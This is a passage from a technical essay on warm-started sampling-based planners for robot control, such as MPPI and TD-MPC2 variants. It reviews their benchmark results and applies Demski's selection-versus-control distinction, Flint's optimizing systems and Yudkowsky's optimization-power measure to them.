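At each control step, the planner runs the policy through the model to get a sequence of $H$ actions, adds noise to it to generate candidates, and scores them. It carries nothing over from the previous step. A candidate's score is the reward for the new requirement plus a multiple of $\log \pi(u|x)$, the log-probability that the policy $\pi$ chooses action $u$ in state $x$. The planner therefore has to query the policy along every rollout.

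The log-probability measures more than distance. The method assumes a *maximum-entropy* policy, one trained to collect reward while staying as random as it can afford. For such a policy, $\eta \log \pi(u|x) = Q(x,u) - V(x)$, where $\eta$ is the weight on randomness, $V(x)$ is the value of state $x$, and $Q(x,u)$ is the value of taking action $u$ there. With a deterministic model and no discounting, $Q(x_t,u_t) = r(x_t,u_t) + V(x_{t+1})$, so the intermediate values cancel along a rollout:

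$$\eta \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \pi(u_t|x_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(x_t,u_t) + V(x_H) - V(x_0).$$

Because all candidates share the starting value $V(x_0)$, the log-probabilities rank them by the old reward $r$ plus the value of everything after the horizon, although the planner has access to neither.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, with 500 episodes per table entry. The new requirements were to keep one joint near zero (half-cheetah and swimmer), to jump higher (hopper) and to move sideways as well as forward (ant). *Greedy-MPPI* also restarts from the policy but leaves out the log-probability. The table gives the total reward for the old and new requirements combined.

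| Robot | Policy alone | Greedy-MPPI | Residual-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,001 | 1,940 | 1,936 |
| Swimmer | −245 | −59 | −60 |
| Hopper | 7,253 | 7,367 | 7,363 |
| Ant | 6,334 | 6,104 | 6,847 |

On three of the four robots, the log-probability gave no benefit beyond that of restarting. On the ant, Greedy-MPPI gained more sideways speed than Residual-MPPI but lost more of the forward progress that the policy was trained for. Results on the ant varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 1,532 for Greedy-MPPI and 648 for Residual-MPPI.

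The log-probability mattered much more in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo Sport*. The reference was GT Sophy 1.0, a learned driver that has beaten the best human players but tends to cut across the grass, and the new requirement was to stay on the course. Over 30 laps, Residual-MPPI reduced the number of time steps off the course from 93 to 9 per lap, while the average lap time rose from 117.8 to 123.3 seconds. Greedy-MPPI left the track at the first corner and never finished a lap. Each of its plans started from the expert's driving, but its score didn't measure driving quality, so even a stationary car could meet the requirement to stay on the course. Restarting each plan from the policy limits the departure at each step, but small departures can still accumulate over many steps.

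No variant combined a carried plan with the log-probability penalty, so the experiments do not show what the restart adds once the penalty is in place. In the single-push example, a penalty alone keeps a carried plan at 5 newtons.

### Learned proposals and learned shifts

A reference can also be a distribution that a network has learned for a class of problems. In 2022, Power and Berenson trained a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network that turns simple Gaussian noise into action sequences suited to the obstacles in view. Their planner kept the flow's noise source fixed and combined its samples with ordinary perturbations of the current plan. Because the noise source was fixed, every round included sensible candidates, however far the plan had moved.

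Sacks and Boots (2022), in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control*, replaced that fixed source with a Gaussian whose mean MPPI updates. The plan is stored as this mean, in the flow's input space, and the flow converts the result into actions. Entries in this space do not correspond to particular time steps, so the planner cannot shift the plan by dropping the first entry and moving the rest forward. Sacks and Boots trained a second network to do the shift. In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the controller outperformed earlier methods, and its performance dropped less when it had fewer samples.

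This planner still measures its step size from the shifted previous plan, so the mean can move away from the learned distribution over many steps. The sampled actions always stay within the machine's limits, however, because the flow ends in a function that squeezes every output into the permitted range.

*Deep Model Predictive Optimization* (2023) instead uses a tested algorithm, standard MPPI, as the reference, and learns its shift and update as corrections to it. A learned gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the standard update to keep, so the controller can retain MPPI's robustness where MPPI already works. The gate does not bound the plan, because the network's own proposal can lie anywhere. On the real quadrotor, the controller had 19% less tracking error than a policy trained end to end with reinforcement learning, and 14% less when a cardboard plate on the drone caught turbulent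 wind.

*Biased-MPPI* takes one candidate from each of several tested controllers and draws the rest around the carried plan. Its derivation shows that the planner then minimizes the expected cost plus the temperature times the KL divergence from the *sampling* distribution. Most of that distribution is around the carried plan and moves with it, so the penalty only weakly ties the plan to the tested controllers. In 50 runs of its pendulum test with randomly altered model parameters, the planner had lower costs than a rule that switched among the three classical controllers supplying its candidates.

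### The case for leaving the policy

In the TD-MPC family, the reference and the planner learn together. TD-MPC2 trains a model, a policy and a value function from its own experience, and scores each rollout by predicted reward plus the learned value of its last state. The policy supplies some of the planner's candidates, and the value function estimates future reward under that policy.

There would be no reason to run a planner that never left its policy. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran TD-MPC2 with and without planning on three simulated bodies, with five seeds each. For a walking robot with few joints, the policy alone did about as well as the planner. For a running humanoid and a running dog, the policy struggled to improve while the planner performed well. For these two bodies, the estimated value of the planner's chosen sequence also rose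 further above the average for the policy's candidates over training. The planner's own model supplied both estimates, so better evidence comes from the measured returns, which agree with the gap that Goh and colleagues found between the policy and the full planner.

Theory also supports this. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of a planner with horizon $H$ and discount $\gamma$ by $2\gamma^H\xi/(1-\gamma^H)$, assuming an accurate model, an ideal planner and a value function that is wrong by at most $\xi$ anywhere. At a discount of 0.99, this worst-case loss from value errors is 198 times $\xi$ for a controller that looks one step ahead and 65 times $\xi$, about a third as much, for one that looks three steps ahead.

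### The case for staying close

A planner that searches for low predicted costs tends to favor plans whose costs the model underestimates. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and the model misjudges each by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, it will underestimate the cost of the best-looking candidate by about 3.2 on average. Errors tend to be larger where the model had little training data. In the racing experiment, the car's model had learned mainly from laps driven by GT Sophy, with some noise added, but Residual-MPPI took the car outside the states those laps covered. Retraining the model on about 100 of Residual-MPPI's own laps again halved the number of steps off the course, from 9.0 to 4.4 per lap, and made the laps slightly faster.

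Lin and colleagues found much larger errors in the value function of TD-MPC2. They compared its estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy chose the actions. The estimates were too high by 15% for a hopper with 4 action dimensions and by 231% for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, they were too high by 746% when it had to cross sliding surfaces and by 2,159% when it had to run.

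They attribute the problem to the difference between the planner and the policy. The planner chooses all the actions the robot executes, so the training data cover the states and actions the planner tends to choose. But the value function must also estimate the value of actions the policy would take. If it overrates one of those, a robot driven by the policy would try the action, and the resulting data would correct the mistake. The planner looks a few steps ahead and chooses a better action instead, so the mistake remains.

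Their theorems support this explanation less than their measurements do. One theorem bounds how much the performance gap between planner and policy can grow from one training iteration to the next. At a discount of 0.99 and a horizon of 3, this upper limit allows the gap to grow 66-fold per iteration, but it does not show that the gap grows. Another derives a minimum distance between the two policies from their difference in return. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a return gap of 50 out of a possible 100, the minimum total variation distance is 0.0025, on a scale from 0 to 1.

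### Moving the policy instead of the plan

If the gap between the planner and its policy causes the problem, changing either one can narrow it. LOOP, an earlier method, keeps the planner close to the policy. Lin and colleagues argue that this harms exploration and note that LOOP did not match the original TD-MPC. Their method, TD-M(PC)², leaves the planner unchanged and adds a term to the policy's training that rewards actions likely under the planner's stored proposals.

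Across 14 humanoid tasks with five seeds each, the constraint raised the average return by more than 100% over TD-MPC2. On seven tasks with simpler bodies, the average gain was slight. A version whose policy only copied the planner's actions did nearly as well on the two tasks where it was tested. The constraint had to be introduced after learning was under way, because applying it from the start sometimes left the robot stuck.

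Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, train the policy to maximize value minus a weighted KL divergence from the planner. A weight of zero gives TD-MPC2, and a very large weight gives the pure imitation of *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*. They report that intermediate weights outperformed both extremes and sometimes learned tasks that neither extreme could. Pure imitation can settle too early on a poor solution, and it copies outdated plans because the stored data mix proposals from many past versions of the planner. They therefore train an additional network to summarize the planner and pull the policy toward that network's output.

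In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) compared these methods with their own, PL-MPC. The table shows some of their results, as average return and standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | Pure imitation (BMPC) | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, trotting | 394 ± 184 | 953 ± 10 | 899 ± 39 | 885 ± 78 |
| Humanoid, walking | 891 ± 43 | 651 ± 34 | 922 ± 8 | 911 ± 7 |
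| Humanoid, running | 196 ± 122 | 358 ± 152 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Humanoid, hurdles | 86 ± 26 | 165 ± 64 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Humanoid, hard balancing | 102 ± 17 | 104 ± 23 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |

Closing the gap between planner and policy usually helped, sometimes greatly, but pure imitation made the humanoid walk worse. Neither imitation nor the constraint made any difference in the balancing task, so something other than the gap was limiting the robot's performance.

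In all these methods the policy follows the planner and the planner samples from the policy, so together they can drift any distance from where training began. A per-step cap allows the same kind of drift, but over control steps instead of training iterations. This drift is desirable for a robot learning to run. If the reference is a controller that has passed safety tests, however, a team would have to freeze a copy of it and measure distance from that copy.

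PL-MPC also restrains the planner without a reference. It trains several value functions and subtracts a penalty from a rollout's final value when their estimates disagree. The penalty grows with the disagreement, and grows faster once the disagreement exceeds its recent average. It does not limit how far a plan can move from the policy, provided the value functions agree about where the plan ends. Boyalakuntla and colleagues treat disagreement as a proxy for error, not a calibrated estimate of it, and value functions trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. PL-MPC also changes how the value function and the policy learn, so its gains on hurdles and balancing do not come from the penalty alone.

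## Whether a warm-started planner selects or controls

If a planner starts each round cold and executes the best of 1,000 candidates, it makes no outcome more than 1,000 times as likely as its base distribution does. The limit fails if the planner carries its plan from one round to the next, even though the sampling within each round is the same. This link between rounds also makes Demski's distinction between selection and control hard to apply.

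### Demski's criteria

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to a 2019 essay sequence on *mesa-optimizers*, learned systems that are themselves optimizers. Under the sequence's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This excludes bottle caps, as intended, but also plants, which achieve complicated goals without any apparent search. Demski thinks a learned system that works this way could be badly misaligned too. He also expects the distinction between selection and control to matter for theories of how an agent can be part of the world it acts on.

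In simulated annealing, his main example of selection, the algorithm can construct any element of its search space and gets a score for each one it tries. Earlier trials do not change how good an option is, and only the final output counts. The simplest case of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others.

A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. Each correction it makes affects both how well the flight goes and which corrections remain possible. Its target counts as small only in comparison with flights that never took place.

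Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller because every move it plays matters, but it finds its moves by searching through explicit possibilities. Demski thinks the best way known to build a powerful controller is to put search inside it. He tries several criteria for separating selection from control and finds cases that fit each one badly.

| Criterion | Selection | Control | Awkward case |
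|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Any option gets a full evaluation | The full outcome is known only when it is too late | Game-tree search uses approximate scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller |
| Effect of earlier choices | None on the quality of later options | They change later options | Multi-armed bandit |
| What counts | The end result (offline) | Every outcome along the way (online) | Evolution is selection but looks online |
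| Point of view | What happens inside the system | How well it does from outside | A game-playing program needs both views |

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Demski calls it a control problem because the player keeps the winnings and losses from every trial, even though pulling one lever does not change the others, which suggests selection. He also suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, and says he remains somewhat confused.

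### Replies to Demski

In a comment on the post, Adam Shimi prefers to distinguish internal search from behavior that, seen from outside, optimizes something, and he treats the first as a special case of the second. Another commenter objected that a system with a wrong model of the world can search hard without optimizing anything in its surroundings. Shimi answered that his claim probably holds if the search converges, because the program's own variables then move reliably toward an optimum.

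One of the mesa-optimizer authors agreed in the same thread that selection and control work better as kinds of analysis. The sequence had focused on selection because a selector given a very unusual input will still output something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had fairly low confidence in that argument.

David Manheim (2019), in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, adds a category beyond selection and control called *direct solution*, such as solving an equation for the best value. He places gradient descent between selection and control because it navigates through the space of options, but regards nearly all its practical uses as selection.

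In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) treats an optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. His example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate with a debugger while it runs, it will still reach the right answer. A ball rolling into a valley also qualifies, but a satellite does not, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

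Under Flint's definition, a pole and any controller that reliably keeps it upright form an optimizing system, whether or not the controller searches. The definition therefore does not settle whether a warm-started planner selects or controls, but his debugger test can be applied to planners. Flint also asks how far a system divides into an engine and an object of optimization. A carried plan is hard to place in that division because it is the object the sampling rounds work on and it also moves the machine.

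None of these writers discusses warm-started planners. The arguments below apply their criteria to such planners and come from published work only where a source is named.

### A planner that starts cold

A cold-started planner resembles the chess program. Within one control step, it has nearly all the features of simulated annealing. It can sample any permitted action sequence as a candidate, and each candidate's rollout gives it a cost that doesn't depend on the other candidates. The planner doesn't affect the pole until it outputs a push.

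Outside the planner, the pole falls or stays up only once, and each push changes the state from which the next search begins. The planner selects within a model, and this selection runs inside a feedback loop. The search connects to the loop only through the measured state it receives and the push it outputs.

A warm start adds another connection between searches, because each one starts from the previous one's result. This makes it unclear whether each search is a complete act of selection or a small correction in a longer process.

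### The case for selection

The planner still generates, scores and compares candidates at every step. The candidates lie close to the carried plan, but for Demski that does not stop the process from being selection. He treats local search as ordinary search over a shorter list, with a controller inside it that chooses where to look next. He makes the same point about estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which fit a model to good solutions and use it to choose new trials. The cross-entropy method is one of these algorithms.

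Comparing candidates is also the only way the planner uses its sensors. In MPPI, the measured position and lean of the pole affect the push only through the candidates' costs, so without candidates the controller would not respond to the pole.

Selection is easiest to see when the planner changes basins. In the robot-and-post example, a single candidate on the left-hand route can outweigh the other 999 if it scores well enough. The planner has then compared two explicit routes and moved to the better one, which is hard to describe as correcting the old route.

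MPPI usually executes the start of a weighted average of its candidates, and it has not scored that average. Demski describes selection as choosing among explicitly given possibilities. iCEM fits that description better because it executes the best sequence it has scored. MPPI comes close only at a low temperature, when one candidate has almost all the weight.

### The case for control

Over thirty rounds, 30,000 candidates can contribute to one push, but the planner never compares them all with one another because each round scores its batch on a different problem. Each round passes only a plan to the next round, which corrects it.

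A warm-started planner also acts on the result of every round. If that result is a bad plan, the planner still executes its first action, whereas simulated annealing can pass through terrible solutions on its way to a good one without acting on any of them. Demski called the bandit a control problem because its rounds have consequences in this way.

In the linear-quadratic limit with unlimited samples, the candidates disappear from the description altogether. Take the two-step example at $s = 0.05$, where $x$ is the deviation and $p$ is the push that the shift has moved to the front of the plan. The whole planner reduces to

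$$u = 0.81\,p - 0.17\,x, \qquad p_{\text{next}} = -0.08\,p - 0.10\,x.$$

A chip performing four multiplications per step would produce the same pushes, up to rounding. Ito and colleagues therefore analyze MPPI in this limit as a feedback controller.

This last argument would wrongly imply that an exact optimizer does not optimize. In the same limit, a cold-started planner reduces to an even simpler feedback law, $u = -0.17\,x$, and an exact optimizer reduces to $u = -0.79\,x$. The candidates drop out because the average has a closed form when costs are quadratic, and the same would be true of any search with a predictable result. The formula shows that the planner *behaves* like a controller that does no searching. The mesa-optimizer definition depends on internal structure, so under it the sampling planner and the chip would still be different kinds of system.

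The formula does isolate the term $0.81\,p$, which the cold-started planner lacks. This term holds the result of earlier rounds, and without it the deviation in this example grows instead of shrinking. The better argument for control is thus that a warm-started planner depends on corrections that build up over many steps.

### A label that depends on the timescale

Both descriptions can be right over different spans of time. During one round, the planner selects, comparing sequences in a model from a fixed state. Over the thirty rounds that a push goes through, it controls the plan, steering it toward a moving optimum and using the cost differences among candidates as its error signal. Over the whole run, the planner and plan together control the pole. On a still longer scale, an engineer may have selected the temperature by trying many values in simulation.

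This view agrees with Demski's closing suggestion and with the mesa-optimizer author's reply. But it could become an excuse to avoid the question, since almost anything is selection at some scale. It is useful only if the choice of description changes what an engineer should expect.

Whether an engineer sees a warm-started planner as selecting plans or as controlling through feedback affects how they diagnose its failures and predict its behavior. Ito and colleagues found that extra samples do not help when exploration is too small. If a controller drops a pole for this reason, the fault lies in the strength of the correction from step to step, which appears only in a description of the whole loop. An engineer who considers only single rounds would expect more samples to fix the problem, because they make each round more accurate. But feedback gains alone cannot predict whether a robot will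 discover the other side of a post, which depends on how many candidate plans there are and how far they reach.

### Four interventions

Interfering with a planner while it runs gives better evidence of whether it selects or controls than its algorithm's name does. The table shows four interventions on the two-step example at $s = 0.05$ with unlimited samples. Except in the knock test, each intervention begins when the deviation is 1 and the warm-started planner has been running for a while, so its carried push is −0.10.

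| Intervention | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the machine still and repeat the planning without shifting | Push of −0.17 every time | −0.26 after one round, −0.72 after ten, −0.78 after thirty |
| Stop sampling | Push of 0 from then on | One push of −0.10, then 0 |
| Knock a resting machine to a deviation of 1 | −0.17, and −0.17 per unit of deviation afterwards | −0.17, then −0.26 per unit of deviation |
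| Replace the plan with zeros | No effect | −0.17 instead of −0.26 for one step |

When the state is frozen, the warm-started planner approaches the exact optimum of −0.79. It is then working on one fixed problem where only the quality of the final plan matters, so the process is as much selection as gradient descent is. The cold-started planner makes no progress because it discards its result every time. This supports describing a warm-started planner as selecting, but only when the state is frozen, which never happens with a real pole.

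Once sampling stops, the warm-started planner replays the rest of its plan. With a longer horizon, the replay could appear to control the machine for a while if the model is exact and nothing disturbs it. But the replayed pushes would not change in response to a gust of wind. Feedback reaches the machine through sampling, so the planner controls the machine by selecting among the plans it samples.

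**Disturbing the plant.** Both planners respond to the knock with the same first push, because neither has a useful plan for it. From the next step on, the warm-started planner responds more strongly because it can add its stored push to the new correction. The response is proportional to the knock, so under small disturbances the planner acts like a simple feedback controller. This no longer holds when the disturbance changes which basin is best. The quadcopter of Mathisen and colleagues, for example, avoided a sudden wall only when its planner had a ready-made maneuver among the candidates to select from.

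Erasing the plan applies Flint's debugger test to the planner's memory. In the two-step example, the planner recovers after one step. The deviation stays about 9% larger than it would have been, but it shrinks at the same rate. Recovery takes much longer for the single push with its optimum at 10 newtons. After thirty rounds, the uncorrected planner pushes with 9.4 newtons. Erasing its whole plan cuts the next push to 0.9 newtons, so most of the optimization behind the 9.4-newton push was stored in the plan. The planner needs another thirty steps to get back to 9.4 newtons.

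With two basins, the effect of erasing the plan depends on when it happens. If the plan returns to straight ahead when the robot is 16 steps from the post and has not yet moved sideways, the robot chooses a side again by chance. If the robot has already moved 0.3 meters to the right, about 159 of 1,000 candidates clear the post on the right and 14 on the left. The new plan passes 0.9 meters to the right of the middle and clears the post. The planner can then recover the choice of side from the robot's position.

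The four tests give a mixed answer that leans toward control. Cold-started and warm-started planners both control the machine, and both compute their corrections by selection. A cold-started planner finishes its selection within one step, so the limits on one batch also apply to each sequence it selects. A warm-started planner spreads the optimization over many steps, each of which poses a new problem and affects the machine. That longer process is better described as control, and the limits on one batch do not apply to it.

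### Optimization power needs a baseline

One way to compare the two planners is to measure how much optimization each performs. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure in bits. It takes the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the actual one without any optimization, and counts how many times 1 must be halved to reach that probability:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{an outcome at least as good})}.$$

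*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result counts as 2 bits of optimisation. The paper's baseline is an explicit *default distribution*, which describes what would happen if nobody acted or if someone took a default action.

Demski regards the baseline for selection as fairly objective, because an observer can compare the output with a random element of the search space. He finds it less clear what an unoptimized baseline for control would be. A warm-started planner illustrates the difficulty because it has two natural baselines, the original base distribution and the last proposal.

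The table reuses the single-push example, with noise of 1 newton, a best push of 10 newtons and no importance-sampling correction. The warm-started planner's push reaches 9.4 newtons after thirty rounds, while the cold-started planner's push is 0.9 newtons.

| Baseline | Warm start (bits) | Cold start (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original base distribution | 69 | 2.5 |
| Last proposal | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Every push from −20 to 20 newtons equally likely | 5.1 | 1.1 |

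Measuring optimization from the last proposal or from the base distribution gives the same result for the cold-started planner, because its last proposal is the base distribution. For the warm-started planner, the two measurements differ by a factor of almost fifty. Measured from the last proposal, the warm-started planner appears to optimize less than the cold-started one.

Even the 1.5 bits overstate what the last round contributed. A planner that skipped the round and executed its carried push would score 1.3 bits, because most samples drawn around that push are worse than the push itself. Measuring each of the thirty rounds from its own proposal and summing the results gives 45 bits, well short of the total of 69.

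Yudkowsky describes a similar effect in how people judge solutions. They give little credit to a solution they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee might never find it, because their baseline already includes human intelligence. Using the last proposal as the baseline likewise leaves out the work of the 29 earlier rounds. That baseline is suitable for measuring what one more round adds. To measure how far the planner has moved from its starting behavior, a designer needs the original base distribution.

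Bits do not measure effort either, since reaching a push over thirty rounds takes far fewer samples than drawing it directly from the base distribution. Manheim argues that this makes the measure hard to apply to gradient descent, which examines a small region closely and never ranks the rest of the space. An optimizer can refine one region and miss a far better one elsewhere, as would a robot that perfected its route past the wrong side of the post. In the comments on Manheim's post, Demski replied that the definition still basically makes sense as a measure, but that the picture of optimization as random search that inspired it does not.

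*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests another baseline, which is to measure an agent against a reference agent, such as one that does nothing. In the two-step example, a deviation of 1 grows to 38 in twenty steps if nobody pushes. It reaches 1.66 with the cold-started planner and shrinks to 0.33 with the warm-started one. The cold-started planner therefore does far better than doing nothing, even though its loop is unstable. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls finding the default distribution "the entire problem", since it has to reflect what is easy or hard in a given environment.

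The bit count also depends on whether outcomes are ranked by the model or by how good they really are. In the single-push example, suppose the model has the wrong optimum and the best push is really 2 newtons. By the model's ranking, the warm-started planner scores 69 bits against the original base distribution. By the real ranking, any push between −5.4 and 9.4 newtons is at least as good as the planner's, and the base distribution almost always produces one, so the planner scores practically zero. The cold-started planner scores about 2.5 bits under either ranking.

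Demski describes this gap as the difference between a map and a territory. The search inside a controller can only be as good as its model, but the controller is judged by what happens in the world. Carrying the plan over from round to round widens the gap here, because the planner follows the mistaken model for thirty rounds instead of one.
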